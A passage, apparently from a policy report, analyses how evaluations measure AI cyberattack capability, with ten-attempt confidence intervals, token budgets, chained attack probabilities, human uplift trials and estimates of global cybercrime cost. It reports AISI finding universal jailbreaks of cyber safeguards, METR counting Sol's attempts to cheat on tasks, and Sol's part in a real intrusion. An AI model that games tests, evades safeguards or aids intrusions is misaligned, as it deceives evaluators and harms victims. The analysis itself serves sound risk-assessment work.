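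Scores on this range rose quickly in 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run by a model. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. In July, The Decoder covered a comparison in which Sol finished in 7 of 10, ahead of even Mythos 5.

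OpenAI reports in the system card that AISI judged Sol, based on its results, able to attack at least small company networks with weak security. AISI defines weak security as no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses to incidents. The judgment assumes that Sol already has access to the network and that someone has directed it to attack. AISI cautions that its ranges are much simpler and smaller than real company networks.

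Doing Life has anti-virus software on every machine and disables some outdated protocols, though AISI considers it about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. Sol never completed Doing Life, but three of its attempts ended within two steps of the goal. Anterola and colleagues call The Last Ones the best public proxy for the kind of autonomy that cyber thresholds describe, but caution that it does not directly estimate success in real crime.

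### What ten attempts can show

Completing an attack shows that a model can do so under the test conditions, but a failure can have many causes other than inability. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

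Chance is another explanation. If a model has the same probability *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.31, so the usual 95% confidence interval after 0 successes in 10 attempts runs from zero to about 31%. On these assumptions, Sol's record on Doing Life is compatible with its being able to complete the range almost one time in three.

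The nonzero scores are just as imprecise. By the same method, a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 35% to 93%, and 2 out of 10 with one from 3% to 56%. These ranges overlap, so even the clearest improvement of Sol over GPT-5.5 is less certain than it looks. AISI has published scores of both 2 and 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones.

Low success rates can still matter to an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts with it would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators would need about 370 attempts without a success to bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate down to 1%.

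In practice, the attempts are not fully independent, because a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason. Attackers also can't always retry freely. They can test a browser exploit on their own computers as often as they like without alerting anyone, but repeated failures inside a monitored network may expose them. The arithmetic therefore applies best to exploit development, which VulnLMP tests. OpenAI doesn't report how many separate campaigns Sol ran in VulnLMP, so outsiders can't calculate an interval for the test that mattered most to the rating.

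### How the computing budget changes the result

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of how much computing it does. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it could have finished with more. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who set the cap at 10 million would have reported that none of the models could complete it.

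The effect also appears outside that one range. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. It also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The Decoder reported a similar finding by Lyptus Research on a different set of tasks, where its estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million.

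Criminals can afford budgets like these. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

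Scores may also stop rising as the token budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether scores were still rising at the largest budget tested. It counted a score as having levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off: the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high score.

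In the same study, models gained almost nothing from more computing on a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. That makes cybersecurity one of the areas where a test with a small computing budget is most likely to underestimate a model's abilities.

OpenAI ran VulnLMP with what it calls high test-time compute, but it doesn't state the compute budget. It also doesn't publish a curve showing how scores changed with effort, as it does for several other tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether Sol was still making progress when the test ended.

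### What users can add

Real users can write better supporting software than an evaluator provides, bring in other models, and correct the model when it goes wrong. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the announcement of the limited release in June, OpenAI concedes that thresholds based on benchmarks "cannot capture every way a model may be used or combined with other tools". This uncertainty was one of its reasons for adding stronger safeguards and releasing Sol in phases.

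Some combinations need very little effort. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress against a target. A model that cannot start an attack may be able to finish one, and an evaluation that always begins from the same point would miss this.

A human expert might also supply the judgment that Sol lacked. The VulnLMP result already reflects some guidance from OpenAI's staff, and it is unclear how much an outside specialist could improve on it.

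Tests can also overstate the danger. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes The Last Ones might fail against a company with a competent security team. Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards that ordinary users face. OpenAI gave the model source code, which attackers often lack for commercial software.

A model's failures in testing have to count as some evidence, because otherwise no developer could ever conclude that a model was below a threshold. Sol failed to produce a complete exploit chain over long campaigns with a large budget, and Irregular independently found it limited against hardened targets. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that Sol could not reliably carry out such attacks alone in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was also willing to conclude the opposite about Astra in August, when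 the evidence had changed. But the evidence about what a capable person could do with Sol is much weaker.

### Whether to give credit for partial progress

Two of the other benchmarks that OpenAI ran on Sol treat unfinished work in opposite ways. OpenAI used both for information only and tied neither to a threshold.

ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack on 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. For each vulnerability, it measures 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The model gets five attempts at each vulnerability, and its score is the share of the 16 capabilities that it demonstrates in at least one attempt. The overall score is the average across all 41. OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. Mowshowitz estimated from the published chart that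 Sol scored above 70%, and saw no clear sign that it would stop improving there.

ExploitGym contains 869 known vulnerabilities. For each one, the model is given an input that already triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a flag. It gets no credit for an exploit primitive alone. Sol did better than the other OpenAI models on this benchmark too.

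A model that demonstrated 12 of the 16 capabilities on every vulnerability but never ran its own code would score 75% under ExploitBench's rule and zero under ExploitGym's. Sol's record on Doing Life can likewise be read as no completions in ten attempts or as three attempts that reached step 21 of 23.

All-or-nothing scoring suits the Critical threshold, which is about whether a model can finish a task without help, and it gives no credit for progress that leads nowhere. Scoring by stages is better for partial uplift, where a person may do the remaining steps, because it shows how much work the model leaves them.

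Even so, a score of 75% does not mean that the model does three-quarters of the work. ExploitBench gives all 16 capabilities equal weight, although some are far harder than others. If the model lacks the capabilities that human experts also find hardest, it may help them very little. And because the benchmark combines five attempts, a model can get credit for capabilities that it never showed together in one attempt.

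Evaluators also have to decide which successes to count. ExploitGym rejects an exploit that uses a different bug from the intended one. This makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but an attacker could use either bug. The choice can greatly affect results. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that Sol completes half the time at about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when attempts to cheat counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The second figure is well beyond what METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably. Some of that cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden code, would be useless outside a test.

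The most direct way to measure partial uplift would be to give skilled people the same task with and without the model and compare the results. OpenAI draws on biology studies of this kind, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work. None of the cyber tests it reported for Sol made that comparison.

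## When help with part of an attack makes the whole attack likelier

A skilled person can do the steps Sol fails at and use Sol for some of the steps they find hard. How much this raises the chance of a successful attack depends on which steps each does well.

### Multiplying the steps

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. For an attack with *n* steps, the probability of success is

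*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability that the attacker completes that step, given that all the earlier steps worked. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this formula to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining first access or moving between machines. They left out any tactic whose failure would not ruin the attack.

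Attackers can often complete a step in more than one way. An intruder might get into a network with a stolen password or through a flaw in a web server. If the routes succeed independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, an attacker who can try both completes the step with probability *a* + *b* − *ab*. So a model that offers a new route adds little if the attacker already has a good one. If stolen passwords work 90% of the time, a second route that works half the time raises the chance of success only to 95%, but if they work 1% of the time, it raises the chance to 50.5%.

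Suppose an attack has six steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The whole attack then has a 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of success. If a model's help raises the chance of completing three of the steps to 90%, the attack's chance of success rises to 9.1%, almost six times as high. Yet if the model cannot do one of the other three steps, it will never complete the attack alone, so it will score zero on a test that counts only completed attacks.

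If one of the steps that the model doesn't help with has a 0.01 chance of success instead of 0.5, the model still multiplies the attacker's overall chance by 5.8, but that chance rises only from 0.03% to 0.18%. Over 1,000 attempts, the model adds about 75 successes in the original case and one or two in the new one.

The effect also depends on whether the model helps with the step that most limits the attacker. Help can multiply a 90% chance of success at a step by at most 1.11, but a 1% chance by up to 100. The table adds two attackers who lack the same scarce step. All the probabilities are invented.

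| Attacker and help | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 0.5; the model lifts three to 0.9 | 1.6% | 9.1% | 5.8 times |
| The same, but one unaided step is at 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.18% | 5.8 times |
| Skilled team: five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.01; the model lifts the last to 0.5 | 0.59% | 29.5% | 50 times |
| Novice: five steps at 0.1 and one at 0.01; the model lifts the last to 0.5 | 0.00001% | 0.0005% | 50 times |

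The same help makes both the skilled team and the novice 50 times as likely to succeed, but the team now succeeds in about three attempts out of ten and the novice in one out of 200,000. Help with part of an attack therefore matters most when the attacker can already do the parts the model can't.

### What the multiplication can hide

The formula is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But if analysts estimate each step separately and multiply the averages, they are assuming that the steps are independent, which can be badly wrong. For example, half of all attackers might be experts who complete each of six steps 90% of the time, and half might be beginners who complete each step 10% of the time. The average for every step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 1.6%. But the experts complete all six steps 53% of the time and the beginners almost never do, so the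 true average is about 27%.

Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for conditional probabilities, but they simplify by treating each tactic as either a success or a failure and by using a single probability for it even when an attacker needs it several times. An intruder who has found one way to move between machines can often reuse it, so the second move may be much easier than the first.

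Estimates of the chance that a whole attack succeeds can differ widely. For an attack that takes over a company's network, Anterola and colleagues took probabilities for each phase from a 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues, which multiply to 8.4%. Test results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones suggest 60%. Anterola and colleagues used the higher figure in their estimates of harm and called the sevenfold gap an open question. Links between the steps could explain some of it, and so could the lack of active defenders on the test network. The chain model is therefore more useful for working out which steps matter than for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

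### The attackers in OpenAI's threat model

OpenAI's cyber threat model for GPT-5.6 prioritizes three scenarios: an intrusion into the systems that control industrial equipment, a flaw in widely used software that would let malicious code spread between machines by itself, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems.

OpenAI gives mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and cybercrime operations as examples of possible attackers. It says their limited technical skills, resources, bandwidth, hardware and budgets prevent them from carrying out such an operation while evading defences.

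A model can make up for a group's shortage of technical skill or people, but it cannot supply specialised hardware. OpenAI's published summary does not specify which shortage holds back which attacker. A criminal group that lacks only a good exploit developer resembles the skilled team in the table, while a terrorist group that lacks nearly everything is closer to the novice.

OpenAI describes the new abilities of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as "broad but shallow". The models can sustain long projects of vulnerability research and exploit development, potentially at scale against unhardened targets. OpenAI argues that this does not necessarily "collapse the bottlenecks", especially for operations against hardened targets. The danger can still grow while the bottlenecks remain. If a model raises a team's chance of getting past its bottleneck from 1% to 5%, the team will still usually fail there, but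 the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed.

### Where a barrier helps

OpenAI's reassurance that a barrier at any one step can stop an attack is largely right when the attacker depends on the model at every step. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of six steps, and unrestricted help from a model would raise each chance to 80%. With that help, the novice would have a 26% chance of completing the attack. A safeguard that blocked the model's help at any one step would cut this to 3.3%, and blocking help at a second step would cut it to 0.4%.

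But a safeguard controls only what the model does. When it blocks a request, the attacker's chance at that step falls back to what they could manage without the model, which may be high. The skilled team in the table would lose nothing if OpenAI blocked help with the five steps the team already does well. Its chance of success would return to 0.59% only if OpenAI blocked help with the step it does poorly on its own. If the team gets a working exploit from the model before a safeguard intervenes, it can carry out the rest of the attack without the model.

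The skilled attacker's advantage is also limited, because the model has to be good at the step the attacker lacks. A team with an experienced exploit developer could make up for Sol's weak judgment and gain a great deal from its capacity to search, but a team short of exploit developers would be relying on Sol for what it does worst.

There is little direct evidence on how common each situation is. The reasons given for the estimates in Murray and colleagues' models often included narrow bottlenecks that, once AI overcame them, would let attackers do much more. For attacks on large infrastructure, the bottleneck was the need for sophisticated exploits, which AI in late 2025 could not yet help with much. However, these reasons came from language models playing the part of security experts. Murray and colleagues also found no consistent tendency for AI to help highly skilled attackers more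 than less skilled ones.

OpenAI makes a more persuasive case about what happens within a single step. Useful help with an attack usually takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a separate jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for each exchange will soon be blocked. If each jailbreak independently had a 95% chance of working, only 0.6% of attempts would get through 100 exchanges in a row.

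That calculation also holds only if the probabilities are independent, which they aren't when a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. In every round of testing that OpenAI had reported by launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as exploit development. AISI had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

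### Experiments with people

A model can make an attack more likely to succeed, faster or cheaper, or let more people attempt it. In Murray and colleagues' models, expected annual harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. The chain covers only the probability of success. Speed and cost mainly affect the number of attempts, although whether an attack works can also depend on speed. For example, Sol's exploit targeted a bug whose fix developers had written but not yet released, and it was useful only because it was ready before users got the fix.

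Few researchers have run controlled experiments on how much AI helps people attack computer systems. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the case of a skilled person with a partly capable model. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (the authorised attacking of systems to find their weaknesses), 26 of whom had sustained or extensive experience. They matched the participants in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company-style network, with a public-facing zone and three internal networks behind a firewall. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

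| Result | People with the model (20) | People without it (20) | Model alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrated the internal networks | 13 | 3 | No |
| Valid security findings, average | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Score weighted by severity, average | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |

All 40 people gained a foothold in the public-facing zone. The biggest difference came at the next stage, where the success rate was 15% without the model and 65% with it. The groups were small, so the true rates could be anywhere from 3% to 38% without the model and from 41% to 85% with it, but these ranges do not overlap. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both more findings and a higher score.

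Working alone, the agent found more vulnerabilities than the average person in either group, so it would have scored well on a test that counted them. But it spent its time on a website system that never got it into the internal networks. One participant who was stuck on the same system redirected the model to a finance application, through which it reached those networks. Another kept going after the model reported that it had no options left, and also got in. A third accepted a similar report and stopped. The participants supplied judgment about which leads to pursue, much like the judgment Sol lacked in OpenAI's test.

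One failed run is weak evidence that the agent could not have got in alone, since 7 of the 20 people with the same model also failed. The experiment used only one network and one model, so its figures do not transfer to Sol or to hardened software. The model's help also did not replace every human skill. Two people without the model got in through a network gateway that nobody with it managed to exploit.

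Yu and colleagues estimated that using the model cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what they paid each person. That was on top of the cost of a skilled person's time, and the experiment did not measure whether people could do the same work in fewer hours with the model.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (2026) gives some evidence on how much AI models speed up reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 novices and 24 experts for more than 109 hours as they analysed two programs. According to a summary of Basque's conference presentation, help from an AI model doubled the rate at which novices understood the software, bringing them up to expert level, while the experts barely improved.

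That result is compatible with the idea that skilled attackers benefit most, because understanding a program is only one step in an attack. Novices can improve at that step much more than experts, who already do it well, and still fail the attack because they lack the other skills it requires.

The evidence that AI helps novices complete whole challenges is weaker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026, which AISI commissioned to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. The chain model would predict this for people who are weak at several steps, but the result does not rule out a modest benefit.

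The trial tested AI from 2025, and RAND's conclusion changed as the technology improved. By June 2026, after comparing newer agents with humans, RAND judged that the AI available that April had put offensive abilities within reach of many more people, including those without special expertise. When an agent can do most of the steps in an attack itself, a novice has fewer steps to fail at.

Hacking competitions give mixed evidence about who benefits from AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, but less-skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Because competitions are not controlled experiments, the teams that chose to use agents may have differed from the others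 in ways that affected the results.

People can also limit what a model achieves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour contest. Poor prompts and missing context often limited them more than the model's reasoning did. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, and the best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. Some participants who knew little about such contests still achieved competitive scores because their experience with AI made up for some of the security knowledge they lacked.

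## How attacks on weakly defended targets add up

A model can add to the damage from cybercrime without making any difficult attack possible. Attackers can choose weak targets, and many organisations run software that is unpatched or no longer supported. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened targets, so it hardly applies to a criminal who uses a model against thousands of small firms with the kind of weakly defended network that AISI judged Sol able to attack. The definition of High fits this case better because it covers the scale of operations.

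Each of these attacks might cost its victim only a few thousand dollars. Whether they add up to serious harm depends on how many succeed and how many would have succeeded without the model.

### Attempts, success and damage

For any one kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues define the expected harm in a year as

*H* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average damage when it does. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0):

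Δ*H* = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

Adding up these differences over every kind of attack gives the total.

Suppose a criminal group makes 10,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success does $20,000 of damage. The expected harm is $4 million a year. If a model raises each of these three numbers by a fifth, the group makes 12,000 attempts, 2.4% of them succeed, and each success does $24,000 of damage. The expected harm rises 73%, to $6.9 million a year, although none of the three changes would look alarming in a test.

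AI can increase the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each success causes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that frontier AI is removing that limit. In phishing, Jackson and colleagues say that AI can produce realistic text and tailor messages to the recipient, and both could make an attempt more likely to succeed. An intruder can also do more damage by using a model to pick out the most valuable files in a stolen database, an example given by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026).

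### What a 1% rise in cybercrime would cost

To give AI developers a baseline for judging added harm, Lukosiute and colleagues estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The total consists of roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses and other institutions, and $100 billion in spending on defence. It leaves out costs that are harder to measure, such as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

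A 1% rise would therefore cost about $5 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $1 billion to $10 billion. The central estimate is five times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 but one-fortieth of OpenAI's $200 billion minimum for severe harm.

No single incident has to come close to either figure. In the British survey behind the business estimate, the worst incident at an affected firm cost an average of £8,260, or about $10,700. At that average, about 470,000 incidents would cause $5 billion of damage.

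An annual total is not directly comparable to the cost of a single incident. A loss of $5 billion a year is also a loss of $14 million a day or $50 billion a decade, so whether it exceeds a fixed sum depends on the period chosen. Half a million small crimes would not meet SB 53's single-incident condition, however much they cost together. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a rough yardstick for annual harm but warn that exceeding it in a year does not mean crossing the legal threshold. Adding up many attacks is more defensible for OpenAI's cut-off, which has no single-incident condition, but OpenAI doesn't specify a period.

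An expected annual loss also does not show how losses are spread over time. A 1% chance each year of a $500 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $5 billion a year, the same as the 470,000 small crimes. But the small crimes would cost about that much every year, while the catastrophe would cost nothing in most years and then far more than anyone could easily absorb.

### How much of the $500 billion anyone has measured

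The business estimate starts from solid data, a British government survey of 2,180 businesses. Of these, 43% reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and about 16% of that group suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. Multiplying these shares by the average cost of the worst incident gives about $726 per business.

Lukosiute and colleagues get from there to a global figure using three multipliers that they label as subjective. They multiply by 3 to cover incidents other than the worst one, by 1.8 to cover the public sector, and by about 32 to go from Britain to the world, assuming that losses are proportional to the size of an economy. The first multiplier is especially uncertain. They considered values from 1, which counts only the worst incident, to about 20, which treats every attack as equally bad. With the other inputs unchanged, global business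 losses would be about $60 billion at the low end and $1.2 trillion at the high end.

The estimate for individuals uses a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which implies an average loss of $49 a year from six kinds of cybercrime. It also depends on what share of all cybercrime against individuals those six kinds represent. The paper gives this share as 30% for 2019 and 14% for 2024, and uses 30% in its printed calculation. With 14%, the estimate for individuals would be about $440 billion instead of roughly $200 billion, and the overall total would be about $740 billion. That total is still inside the published interval, which is more trustworthy than the point estimate.

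The total also covers much more than hacking. Bank and card fraud accounts for 78% of the $49, and a model that is good at writing exploits would affect that fraud mainly by helping criminals steal the data they use for it. Spending on defence also does not necessarily rise in step with crime. Excluding that spending, a 1% rise in losses and clean-up costs comes to $4 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could detect the effect of AI in figures this rough. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, while the confidence interval is $900 billion wide. The 1% in the example therefore illustrates the scale of the problem and is not an estimate of how much any model has added.

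### Models of how much AI adds

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating the added harm. Researchers choose representative scenarios, break each one into the factors that determine its harm, and estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then select indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how the factors would change at each score. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation whose result reflects the experts' uncertainty. One advantage of a numerical estimate over a phrase like "significantly increases risk" is that later evidence can show the estimate to be wrong.

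Murray and colleagues applied this method in their nine models of cyberattacks. (Anterola and colleagues cite the same study under Barrett, another of its authors.) The baselines come from historical data, which an expert checked, but the effect of AI is estimated by judgment. For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The attackers in this scenario break in through internet-facing software, steal the firm's data, encrypt its files, and demand payment both to restore the files and to keep the data private.

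The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they attack, than about probabilities of success. This makes the harm from mass crime especially hard to estimate, because it depends so much on the number of attempts. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language models predicted less total harm than the human experts did.

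In seven of the nine scenarios, the researchers estimated that the AI of late 2025 already raised expected harm. No single factor accounted for most of the estimated increase. AI added attackers and attempts, and it also made attacks more successful and more damaging. This supports using the whole formula instead of looking only at whether a model can complete an attack. But the researchers assumed that attackers could get around all of a model's safeguards, and they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They also inferred the effects of AI from two benchmarks of hacking skill, neither of which tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for phishing have an especially weak basis.

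Anterola and colleagues also calculated a global total for a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone could use. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimated how many more attempts AI would cause and how often those attempts would succeed. For password phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. They assumed AI would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion of damage.

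The table groups their ten kinds of attack into three. The last three columns show the added harm from models with different success rates on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Added by a model that never completes the range | Added at GPT-5.5's level (2 of 10) | Added at Mythos Preview's level (6 of 10) |
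|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, email fraud, common malware, ransomware against small firms | 260 | 49.65 | 49.65 | 49.65 |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | 150 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Attacks on hardened organisations, software suppliers and critical infrastructure | 90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | 49.9 | 55.9 | 67.9 |

On these figures, a model that never completed the range would still add almost three-quarters as much harm as Mythos Preview. This follows directly from the assumptions, because Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for low-skill crime themselves and kept them the same whatever the model scored on the range. The result therefore does not show that a threshold based on complete attacks misses most of the damage. They call the dominance of low-skill crime "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding".

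Only the $500 billion total and the scores on the range come from outside sources. The researchers chose the ten baseline figures to add up to that total, and they guessed the increases in attempts. They also assumed that a model would succeed against real companies as often as it does on the range. The $67.9 billion estimate falls to $13.6 billion if the true cost of cybercrime is at the low end of the confidence interval, and rises to $136 billion if it is at the high end. They estimate that safety filters would reduce the $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, but the size of that reduction is also a guess.

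The calculation also leaves out the main way partial uplift does harm, which is by helping people who would have attacked anyway. It counts only the extra attempts that AI brings about. For attacks that use zero-days against hardened organisations, the researchers assume a baseline of 2,500 attempts a year, with a 20% success rate and $50 million of damage per success. If AI raised these attackers' success rate to 25%, it would add $6.25 billion of damage a year, about 100 times the increase they estimate for that kind of attack. Their small figure for skilled attacks is therefore not evidence that skilled attackers gain little.

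The total also excludes any benefit of AI to defenders, although Anterola and colleagues note that defensive AI is probably most mature against phishing and common malware, where their estimate of added harm is largest. If defenders prevented half of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

### Whether a catastrophe threshold should cover ordinary crime

OpenAI acknowledged in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for spreading AI-based defence, that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage" to attackers. It also noted that attackers find plenty of ageing systems and badly patched software to exploit.

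OpenAI says Sol's safeguards are meant to prevent the company's three catastrophic scenarios and also "spray and pray" operations, in which moderately skilled individuals or small groups attack many unhardened targets in the hope that some will be vulnerable.

On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. A system that blocked four-fifths of harmful help could prevent much of the damage AI would add through mass crime, but the requests that got through might still be enough for a catastrophe.

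OpenAI's argument that an attacker would need too many separate jailbreaks applies less well to fraud, because a scammer may need only one convincing message and can then send it to thousands of people.

There is a strong case for leaving most of this harm to ordinary security and policing. Societies already deal with frequent, limited losses. Banks block suspicious payments, companies restore files from backups, and police investigate the gangs responsible. None of this works perfectly, but defenders can learn from one attack before the next, which they may be unable to do after a catastrophe.

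A threshold low enough to cover diffuse crime might also fail to distinguish between models. A 0.2% rise in cybercrime would add $1 billion a year, and on Anterola and colleagues' assumptions, even a model that could not complete a network attack would add about 50 times as much. If almost every widely used model crossed the threshold, developers could not use it to decide which ones needed the strictest controls. They also could not check the result against crime figures, because the effect would be too small to see.

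Strict controls would also hinder defenders. OpenAI argues that broad access to cyber capabilities currently helps defenders more than attackers. It plans to get AI-based defence to small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security companies and other intermediaries. ChatGPT users already send more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

The main argument on the other side is the size of the losses. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that WannaCry, the global computer worm of 2017, cost no more than about $10 billion, a small fraction of the annual cost of cybercrime. They therefore suggest that frameworks focused on single disasters may have a "blind spot", although they accept that cybercrime need not count as catastrophic. The catastrophes that thresholds are meant to prevent would be far larger than anything on record. According to GovAI's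 *Threat Modeling* page, a 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe found that a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack so far.

The two kinds of harm require different evidence. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti, the main bottleneck to another worm like WannaCry is an exploit that spreads without user action, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. A test can show whether a model can build such an exploit, but not whether it will cause 1% more fraud, because that depends on how many criminals use the model and what they would have done otherwise. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as AI-written code in malware and having a panel of experts regularly judge whether the increase is large enough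 to matter.

A capability threshold for catastrophe is therefore poorly suited to controlling ordinary cybercrime, but developers still can't ignore that crime. The EU's Code of Practice requires them to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which Lukosiute and colleagues think could include a large increase in smaller attacks. Ordinary cybercrime can also become a disaster. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a 2022 ransomware campaign against Costa Rica's government that led the country to declare a national emergency. If a fixed share of ransomware attacks cause emergencies like this, a model that helps criminals carry out more attacks will also lead to more emergencies, even if it never makes any one attack more sophisticated.

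## What models rated below a threshold have done in real intrusions

Since August 2025, AI developers have published detailed accounts of attackers using their models against real organisations. Most come from Anthropic, which has never had a settled cyber threshold, so its cases can't show that a threshold was too high. They show what attackers achieved with models of limited ability. The 2025 cases, for instance, happened before AISI had seen any model complete The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

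OpenAI did have a threshold, called Critical, and had just rated GPT-5.6 Sol below it when the model took part in an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This case fits the question more closely, although the intrusion began as a test, with safeguards off and no human attacker.

### Data extortion by one criminal in 2025

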